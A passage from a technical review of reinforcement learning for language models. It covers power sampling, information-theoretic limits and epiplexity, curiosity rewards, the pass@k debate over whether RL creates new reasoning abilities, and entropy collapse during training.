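| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On maths, power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning, but lowering the temperature alone produced most of the gain. The largest advantage over GRPO that Karan and Du report, 59.8 points in the last row, is misleading because training had made that model worse at programming. All the models were small, and their GRPO training was on maths, not code.

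The method needs no verifier because it treats the probability the model assigns to an answer as a sign of quality. It should therefore do badly where the model is confidently wrong. It also generates about nine times as much text for every answer, whereas training happens only once. Later work develops the idea further. For example, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, to guide power sampling.

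When Karan and Du allowed many attempts per problem, the share solved by power sampling converged to the share solved by ordinary sampling. Power sampling found solutions in fewer attempts, but there is no sign that it solved problems the base model never could. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can make a model solve such problems.

### What coin flips add to a computer

*Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, 1956) examined whether a computer that flips coins as it works can solve problems that no ordinary program can. It showed that the coin does not enlarge what the machine can compute, provided that an ordinary program can calculate the coin's chance of landing heads.

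Suppose a coin-flipping machine gives the right answer more than half the time. An ordinary machine can work through the possible sequences of flips and add up the probabilities of those that lead to each answer. Only one answer can pass 50%, so the ordinary machine stops when one does and outputs it.

The condition on the coin matters because if no program can calculate the coin's chance of heads, a machine can estimate the digits of that number by counting heads, and so do something no ordinary program can. This new ability comes from the information in the coin's bias. A fair coin's flips are unpredictable, and an endless series of them will almost certainly form a sequence that no program could print, but nobody can use the coin to produce a particular sequence of that kind on demand.

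Randomness can still save time. Trying every sequence of 100 flips takes about 10³⁰ runs, so the ordinary machine in the argument above may be too slow to be practical. Suppose there are a million boxes, half of which contain a prize, and whoever hid the prizes knows the order in which a program will open the boxes. The program may have to open 500,001 boxes to find a prize. A program that picks boxes at random needs two tries on average. As in Turing's argument for random search, this works because many of the possible choices succeed. With a single prize, a random search would open about 500,000 boxes on average.

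A pseudorandom generator is usually good enough for this purpose. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with quicksort, a sorting method that can use random choices. By definition, no quick test can tell a strong generator's numbers from truly random ones. Quicksort therefore can't run noticeably slower with those numbers, because timing it would then be such a test. However, nobody has proved that strong generators exist.

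### What processing can't add

Information theory sets a different limit. The *data-processing inequality* concerns mutual information, which is how many bits one thing reveals on average about another. Let W be a fact about the world, X some data about it, and Y anything made from X alone, with or without random numbers. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Random sampling can't give a model facts about the world that it never received. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and a model reads one report of the result from a source that is right 90% of the time. The report contains 0.53 bits of information about who won. If the model passes it on but randomly reverses it 10% of the time, the new version is right 82% of the time and contains 0.32 bits. The model can write a thousand different articles about the election, but together they can't contain more than the original 0.53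 bits about the winner.

The inequality does not apply to a process that receives information from outside. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes this distinction for models that train on generated text. Randomness inside the process can change what a model explores, but it adds no information about a source unless it is linked to something correlated with that source. A laboratory result or a person's choice can provide such a link. In an example from the web note *ai cannibalism*, a person picks one of 1,024 outputs from a model. Because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the choice adds at most ten bits that were not in the model.

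The inequality also doesn't measure how hard information is to use. An encrypted message and its key determine the original text, so decrypting the message adds no information in this sense, but the decrypted version is far more useful to a reader. Nottingham, who defends the inequality in a blog post, thinks objections based on computing power are beside the point. They don't refute the inequality as a theorem about mutual information. But the inequality doesn't rule out a model getting better at mathematics by working on what it already has, because axioms already determine every theorem they imply, so proving one adds no information in this sense either.

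*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* goes further, claiming that generated data improves a model only when the loop includes an outside signal, such as a maths verifier. Power sampling gives some reason to doubt that the signal is necessary, since it raised accuracy without one, although Karan and Du did not train the models on the results. Even a proof checker's verdicts follow from its fixed rules, so they would contain no new information for a reader with unlimited computing power. They help a model because it can't work out in the time available which of its proofs are valid.

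### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues start from this difference between unlimited and limited observers. Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. The rules and the training algorithm fit in a short program, so by the usual measures the trained network contains hardly any information beyond them. Yet the network takes up megabytes and plays better than any person. Someone who has the short program but lacks the computing power to run it does not have the network's knowledge of chess.

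They propose a measure called *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. Imagine describing some data in two parts. The first is a program that predicts the data, and the second lists whatever the program failed to predict. The best program P* is the one that makes the total description shortest, among all programs that run within a time limit T:

P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

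Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, |P*|. The second term, calculated for P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to an observer with that much computing power.

A million fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity. A very short program can assign equal probability to heads and tails, and a longer program wouldn't predict the flips any better, so nearly all of the description is in the second part. A million repetitions of "01" also have almost no epiplexity, because a short program predicts them perfectly. Data with high epiplexity need a long program that captures many regularities.

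Pseudorandom numbers show why the time limit matters. If a strong generator turns a 100-bit seed into a million bits, an observer with unlimited time could try every seed and would find only 100 bits of randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that to any observer restricted to reasonably fast programs, the output has almost a million bits of randomness and almost no structure. The computation adds only noise for that observer, so a random number generator alone gives a model nothing to learn.

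Other computations do create structure. Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and a fixed rule sets its next value from its current value and its two neighbours' values. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They estimated epiplexity from each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts. The estimate is roughly the area between the training loss curve and its final level, so it is large when a model keeps improving for a long time.

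With rule 15, the model quickly learned to predict perfectly. With rule 30, it made no progress, and the final rows looked like noise. With rule 54, its predictions improved slowly throughout training, which gave a high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, and none involves chance after the starting row. Only rule 54 produced patterns that were regular enough for the model to learn but complicated enough to take a long time.

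This answers the objection that a closed system can never produce anything worth learning. The data-processing inequality still holds, because epiplexity measures something else, so no amount of computation on the election report will reveal who really won.

How much can be learned from data also depends on the learner. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. A model that trains on its own unselected samples, drawn at temperature 1, is an extreme case. Its predictions already match the source exactly, so on average its loss can't fall, and the area under the curve is zero. A different model could learn a great deal from the same text, but the original model can't gain anything unless something selects or transforms the samples first.

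The theory has other gaps. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow without limit as the data get larger. The proof guarantees only that it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's size, which is very slow, although they estimate that for some natural data it grows much faster, as a power of that size. They also stress that epiplexity measures all structure, whether or not a given task needs it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that leaves out how learning is carried out, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will find the structure.

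Direct tests have so far been small. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on each of five kinds of text. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity tended to do better on other tasks, with a correlation of 0.88, but five models are too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers then used epiplexity to choose training data. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on that data averaged 43.3% on a set of tests, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier selection method and 42.2% with no selection. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply the same measure to models that set their own tasks.

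### The noisy television

An agent that looks for new experiences needs to tell structure from noise. One popular method gives it a "curiosity" reward equal to its error in predicting what it will see next. In an unexplored corridor, the error is high at first and falls as the agent learns the layout, so the agent moves somewhere new.

Random images can disrupt this method. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues placed a curious agent in a virtual maze with a television that showed an unpredictable picture whenever the agent changed the channel. The agent could earn a steady curiosity reward by changing channels, and it learned to reach the maze's goal much more slowly than it did without the television. In effect, a real learning system had the problem that Hughes and colleagues describe in their thought experiment about a television showing pure noise.

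Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random, and the reward is the squared prediction error. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which always earns a reward of 0.25. If the screen always shows 1, the reward falls from 0.25 to zero as the agent learns. An agent that maximises this reward will prefer the random screen, although it has nothing left to learn there.

A better reward is the amount by which the error *falls*. This is zero for the random screen once the agent predicts 0.5, and for anything the agent has already mastered. Su and colleagues use a version of this idea to train a model that writes training text for a second model, the learner. The writer's reward is the drop in the learner's loss on a store of past text, so noise and trivial repetition both get almost no reward. The learner did better on a standard set of language tests with this text than with text from a writer without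 this training. Su and colleagues don't need a verifier to compute the reward, but they do have to train the learner as they go.

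## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or make existing ones more frequent?

Softmax gives every text some probability, so no solution is strictly impossible before reinforcement learning. In practice, whether an ability counts as new depends on how rare the solution was before training. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one attempt in five to four in five, it has made an existing ability more frequent. If the model failed a thousand times before training and then starts to succeed regularly, most people would call the ability new. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether, and how often, reinforcement learning produces changes as large as the second.

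### Why a model can't learn from problems it always fails

Reinforcement learning needs a success to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what happens in GRPO when there is none. The part of the update that depends on rewards is a sum over the group's attempts:

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the problem, yᵢ is an attempt and Aᵢ is its advantage. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. When every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages and the whole sum are 0. Cai and colleagues call such a set of attempts a *zero-advantage group*.

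If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 98% chance (0.999¹⁶) of containing no success. Training would have to visit the problem 63 times on average to produce one. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, so each problem got about two visits, or 34 attempts. In such a run, the model has only a 3% chance of solving a one-in-a-thousand problem even once.

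The hard part is getting the first success, because the normalisation gives a rare success a lot of weight. If c of the G attempts succeed, the advantage for each success simplifies to √((G − c)/c). One success in 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success when half the attempts succeed.

A model can sometimes learn to solve a problem it almost always fails by practising on other problems, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, so 98% of its groups contain no correct solution and it learns nothing from them. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the model solves the long problem 11% of the time, and only 16% of groups contain no correct solution. It can then learn from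 a problem it could rarely learn from before, without anyone showing it a solution. The experiments below give conflicting results on how often this happens.

### The dispute over pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues started the dispute in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open Qwen and Llama models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. On six sets of maths problems, the trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Another trained model started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but lost that lead as attempts increased.

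Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and had made some rarer solutions disappear. As evidence, they showed that the trained models' solutions had low perplexity under the base models, meaning the base models already gave those solutions a relatively high probability. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

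One objection is that a model can score well on pass@k by guessing. The answers in AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the easier GSM8K set, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were five of six and four of six. They also tested programming, where a guess almost never passes all the unit tests, and report the same pattern. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole effect, though the hand checks covered few of the hardest problems.

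Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researchers compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with its trained version, and the trained version scored higher at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

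There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a language model with eight billion parameters as the judge and manually checked its reliability. If the base model gets more of its answers by luck, a judge that sometimes accepts bad reasoning would mostly help the base model, so that error can't explain the result. A judge that rejects sound but untidy reasoning could explain some of it.

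Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though the verifier looks only at the answer. Let c be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. In a large group, the average advantages are

(1 − c)(α − β) / σ for sound reasoning, and −c(α − β) / σ for faulty reasoning,

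where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. If a fifth of the attempts are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, a sound attempt gets an advantage of +0.97 on average and a faulty one gets −0.24.

The proof assumes that the group contains both successes and failures, so it doesn't apply to problems the model always fails. It explains why sound reasoning becomes more common, as Yue and colleagues would also expect.

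Another reply was that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, claims that prolonged reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Later studies have tested this claim on other tasks and on a later ProRL model.

### Why the range of solved problems can grow or shrink

Cheng and colleagues found both effects in the same experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on maths, then tested them on several kinds of task with up to 1,024 attempts. The most common result, especially in maths, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base models rarely solved, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The Gemma model's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, but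 its pass@1 fell. On a set of programming contests, training on maths alone and training on maths plus 5,000 programming problems changed Qwen's pass@1024 in opposite directions.

To see how the solutions had changed, they collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from each version of Qwen. A language model described the strategy behind each answer and grouped similar ones. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model. In one programming question, the base model's 16 answers used three strategies, while all 16 of the trained model's answers used one of those three, a search method.

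But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used a faster binary search. This doesn't prove that these strategies were new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

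Cheng and colleagues explain the results with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning changes how likely the language model is to pick each strategy. In the limiting case they analyse, training keeps the strategies that worked best on related training problems and drops the rest. The remaining strategies keep their old proportions relative to one another.

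Suppose the base model picks strategies X, Y and Z with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and training removes X. The probabilities of Y and Z then rise to 60% and 40%. The model becomes twice as likely to solve a new problem that needs Z on each attempt, but it can no longer solve one that needs X. If many test problems need strategies that training has suppressed, pass@k falls at large k even while pass@1 rises.

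The same mechanism can also raise pass@k at large k. If the right strategy has a probability of one in 10,000, the model has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the probability to one in 100, success within 1,024 attempts is almost certain. A large gain in pass@1024 is therefore possible without any new strategy, so the improvement on BoxNet doesn't show that the model invented one. The theory can't rule out invention either, since it assumes a fixed list of strategies.

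The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and tried reinforcement learning at different points during pre-training. When applied after only four billion tokens of text, reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose. Pass@32 fell during reinforcement learning only when the model had first learned to imitate written solutions through supervised fine-tuning.

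Bansal and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, narrows what a model tries. This can't easily explain the maths results of Yue and colleagues, who also used models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The number of attempts may explain part of the difference, because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 and many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found came at higher numbers. Reinforcement learning worked less well on harder maths problems. Adding ten billion tokens of maths-heavy text to the pretraining helped more than making the model four times larger. Sampling more attempts per problem did not change the final result.

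### How much of the gain is new?

A model can also score better because it finishes more of its answers. Reasoning models write long solutions, and evaluators cut them off at a fixed number of tokens. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, which gives a score of 30%. If training teaches it to finish 90% of its attempts and it still gets half of the finished ones right, its score rises to 45%, even though its finished answers are no more accurate.

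In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026), an independent researcher, separated this effect from others in 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yang compared each model's scores on physics and maths problems with those of the reasoning model it was trained from. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, changes in how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the changes in score, both gains and losses. On the problems where the trained models had gained most by finishing at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their bases 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the bases scored 80%.

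For sixteen of the models, the base model nearly always finished within the token limit used in training. These models improved mainly by getting the answer right more consistently. Yang checked 26 problems where a particular step had made the difference between right and wrong, and in every case the base model had also written that step in at least one of its other attempts.

Yang calls the remaining part of the gain *reach*. Let U be the problems on which the base finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong, and U′ the problems on which the trained model does the same. For a test of n problems,

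reach = (1/n) × [ Σ over U of pass@1(trained) − Σ over U′ of pass@1(base) ]

The subtraction corrects for chance failures. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, so each model will seem to solve some problems that the other can't. On all four test sets, reach was at most 2.1 percentage points.

Even these apparent successes mostly failed closer checks. Yang examined 121 cases in which a trained model had solved a physics problem that its base had got wrong eight times. With 56 more attempts, the base solved 87 of them. Another 22 no longer fitted the description when Yang generated new answers, and nine differed only in the form of the answer, which left three real cases. Yang also read 23 cases from a different token limit, without giving the base extra attempts, and found two more, for a total of five out of 144.

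The strict definition of reach leaves out problems that the base model never solved but on which it ran out of tokens at least once. These problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain. For ProRL v2, the ProRL model among the 20, counting them as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points. ProRL v2 trained for 3,000 steps and produced two of the five real cases, which gives some support to the idea that long training helps. But among the 16 models with a known number of training steps, longer training was only weakly related to reach. All 20 models started from base models that had already learned to reason at length, so there may have been less for reinforcement learning to add.

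In a separate experiment, Yang trained an eight-billion-parameter model on hard physics problems for up to 60 updates. Repeated practice on 60 problems raised the share of attempts that solved them from 10% to 28%, but had no effect on 293 other hard problems. Yang also tried to supply the missing knowledge, for example by adding hints to the prompt or showing a teacher's derivation. None of the four methods Yang could evaluate did clearly better than ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. The run was short and most versions used only one random seed, so a smaller benefit could have gone unnoticed.

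Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how training changed a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into simpler features that people can often interpret. They trained one autoencoder on 13 stages of the same training run so that each feature kept the same meaning across them. The features that grew stronger mostly corresponded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas, while those that grew weaker had more to do with the content of the problems.

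Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the base model's activity without changing its weights. On a test that required both the right answer and the right format, this raised accuracy from 5% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format, so much of the early gain came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read. After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the reasoning.

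In the same study, a different small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before training and right afterwards. These problems were already within the base model's reach, because it had got them wrong only in its single greedy answer. With random sampling, it solved them 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

### How known skills combine into new solutions

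A model can find a solution it has never produced before by combining skills it already has. If each of five steps can use any of ten skills, there are 100,000 possible sequences, and the model needs to have practised only the ten skills. Once the model has produced a useful sequence by chance, reinforcement learning can in principle make it common.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task in which they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. For example, one rule shortens "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter, and earned a reward if its answer had the right format and ended with that letter.

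The model had only 256 tokens for each answer, just enough to apply one rule at a time at the lowest of five difficulty levels. Each higher level adds one step, so the model has to find a shorter route. At the two highest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on only the three lower levels, the model solved problems at the two highest levels within 16 attempts.

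It did this by combining steps. Under the original rules, the model has to reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The trained model learned to go straight from "bae" to "a", a valid shortcut that was not in its pretraining data. It also learned to apply two separate rules at once. For the first several thousand rounds of training, it mainly got better at the basic steps. Shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 rounds and overtook the basic steps at about 12,500.

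Simply copying successful attempts worked less well. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which discards failures and trains the model to imitate the successes. The imitating model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it used many invalid shortcuts. GRPO avoids more of these because it also learns from failures. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain it gives a total proportional to

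k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If four of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the four successes and nine of the 12 failures, the difference between the two rates is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, while rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy it from the two successes.

The pretraining data strongly affected whether models discovered the shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often this data contained several shortening steps in a row. Models that had mostly seen isolated steps did not reliably discover the shortcuts, even when they had seen as many shortening steps in total as a model that did learn the shortcuts.

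Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a general language model with four billion parameters, which had to simplify logical circuits. They first taught it the single steps. At the four levels where a solution written in single steps would exceed the token limit, it rarely solved a circuit even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at those levels, with 16 attempts per circuit. It could also apply its shortcuts to new variable names, and it correctly used a related shortcut that training had never required on seven of nine circuits.

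These are the clearest examples of solutions that the base model did not produce in practice. But the difficulty came from the token limit, and the base model had already learned the rules for the longer route. Under Yang's method, much of this improvement might count as finishing within the limit. It is partly a matter of definition whether a shorter method is a new ability or a more efficient use of an old one. People make a similar advance when they turn a long derivation into a lemma they can use in one step.

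Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine the functions. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested when this works using a similar task. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit number to the end, and another adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each problem requires two to four operations and includes both kinds.

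Qu taught three small models to carry out each operation almost perfectly and then gave some of them 100 or 300 examples of combined operations. The table shows their pass@1 on new combinations before and after the same reinforcement learning.

| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
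| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Without combined examples, two of the three models learned nothing from reinforcement learning, even though they had mastered both operations. Gemma did learn, which Qu later traced to a few early successes. In 64 attempts at each of 2,000 training problems, Gemma had solved only six problems at least once. GRPO could reinforce those successes, and Gemma then began to solve other problems.

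Reinforcement learning also sometimes let the model solve a wider range of problems. After 100 combined examples, Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 rose from 18% to 48.2%. Where the model could already solve nearly everything in 64 attempts, most of the improvement was in pass@1.

Models that had learned only the first operation made no progress when given either 0 or 100 combined examples. With 300, they solved a few combinations before reinforcement learning and between 17% and 40% afterwards. Yet they still failed almost every time at the second operation on its own. Testing skills separately can therefore miss something a model can do as part of a longer task.

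### What a teacher's solutions add

If a model never solves a problem, another source can supply the first solution. Cai and colleagues did this with five models of seven or eight billion parameters. They sampled up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones a model solved rarely or never. A stronger teacher then wrote solutions for ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that were just out of reach. Cai and colleagues trained the model to imitate these solutions, then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the process three times, measuring the model's limits again each time.

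On two years of AIME problems and a standard maths test, the new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Reinforcement learning without the method's additions lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each problem once for each model. The new method solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

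The size of the gain is uncertain. The AIME tests are so short that a few extra solutions change the score a lot. Ordinary reinforcement learning also did better than the new method for Qwen3-8B on two of the three tests. Some of the base scores are surprisingly low. In one attempt, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems and 15.2% of the standard test, even though Wen and colleagues trusted it to judge other models' reasoning. If it scored badly because its answers were cut off or in the wrong format, some of the reported gain may come from fixing that.

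The result also doesn't show that a model can extend its own limits without help, because the teacher's solutions supply information from outside the model. Even a few solutions may help a lot, since each can show a technique that applies to many problems. The new method differed from ordinary reinforcement learning in both the teacher's solutions and the choice of problems, so the 9.8 points can't be credited to either one alone.

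Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also depends on outside information, because people or programs supply the problems and the correct answers. But the answers don't show the model how to solve a problem that it always fails, and it learns nothing from problems that it always solves. To keep improving, the model needs a steady supply of problems that it solves some of the time. Practice on easier problems can provide more of these, as in the letter-rewriting task. Without that supply, the model will become more reliable at what it can already do and then stop improving.

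### How the answer depends on the test

The number of attempts can decide whether an ability looks new. Du and colleagues' base model solved 60% of its 29 problems within four attempts and all of them within 64. Had they stopped at four, about 12 problems would have seemed beyond it. The letter-rewriting task gives much stronger evidence of a new ability, because the base model failed in all 32,768 attempts at the hardest problems. Its average success rate on them was probably below one in 10,000, but this doesn't prove that it could never succeed.

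The kind of task matters too. In maths, the open base models can already solve many test problems given enough attempts, so pass@k can fall much further than it can rise. The large gains came on tasks where the base model rarely succeeded but had most of the necessary skills. Some of those tasks were artificial, with a small set of known rules and a perfect checker. In ordinary mathematics or scientific work, the basic skills are harder to identify, and there are far more ways to combine them.

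All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't establish what reinforcement learning does in the largest commercial systems. In Yang's study, four of the five models with at least seven billion parameters had more reach than any smaller model. Part of this advantage came from a grader that was too strict about how larger models wrote their answers, and Yang leaves open whether reach grows with size. The amount of training also differed widely, from at most 60 updates in Yang's own training experiment to more than 12,500 in the letter-rewriting task. The shortcuts in that task had barely begun to appear after 5,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed them.

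## Why do reinforcement-learning runs lose variety and level off?

Longer training can bring out abilities that a short run misses, but only while the model's attempts differ enough to earn different rewards. Many runs lose most of this variety early. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter maths model. The randomness in its choices fell sharply in the first 50 steps and soon almost vanished.

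They measured *policy entropy*, which is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in its answers. For one answer y with |y| tokens, the average is

(1 / |y|) Σₜ Hₜ

where Hₜ is the entropy at position t. Policy entropy is the mean of this number over many prompts and sampled answers. Xu and colleagues' model started at about 0.25. A model would get that score if it was certain of nine tokens in ten and chose the tenth from 12 equally likely options. An average near zero means that even the few real choices have gone.

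### How rewards narrow a model's choices

A reward can raise or lower entropy, depending on which token is rewarded. The three-token model from the first section starts with the same entropy as 2.3 equally likely tokens. Rewarding its rare third token, as in the earlier example, raises that number to 2.9. Rewarding the common first token by the same amount raises that token's probability from 66.5% to 77% and lowers the number to 2.0.

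Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a general rule. Under simplifying assumptions, the change in entropy at one position is proportional to

−E[A × L × π]

Here π is a token's probability, A is its advantage, and L is the logarithm of its probability minus the average logarithm. L is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones, so entropy falls when the common tokens tend to be the successful ones. This is usually the case, because a well-trained base model already favours steps that work. Penalties can also reduce variety, because although penalising a common token spreads its probability over the others, penalising a rare one mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely.

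The process then reinforces itself. The model samples its most probable tokens more often, so they collect more of the later rewards. It tries the alternatives less often, so it has fewer chances to learn that one of them is better. Eventually all eight attempts in a group use the same approach and earn the same reward, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

Low entropy also limits how much a model can learn from one update. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Han Shen that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the update, can be no longer than 2H, where H is the policy entropy. The limit is 0.5 at an entropy of 0.25 and 0.02 at an entropy of 0.01.

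Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes such a collapse in a small agent that answers questions by running searches. The agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Its attempts at the same question became more alike, their rewards differed less, and learning stalled. The run didn't crash, but Verma argues that more training would only have reinforced the narrowed choices. This was a single run, and the published curve interpolates between the logged values, so the exact shape of the fall is unknown.

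### Trading entropy for accuracy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that accuracy and entropy followed a simple curve when nothing was done to protect entropy:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is performance on a test, H is policy entropy, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. Entropy can't go below zero, and exp(0) is 1, so the formula implies that performance can't exceed b − a.

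As a made-up example, let a be 0.2 and b be 0.9. The formula then gives a score of about 50% at an entropy of 0.7, 62% at 0.35, and 70% at zero. Because exp(H) is the effective number of tokens, the predicted score rises in a straight line as that number falls. Going from two effective tokens to one adds 20 points in this example, and the formula allows no further gain because entropy can't fall below zero.

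Most of the trade of variety for performance happens early in training. According to a blog summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

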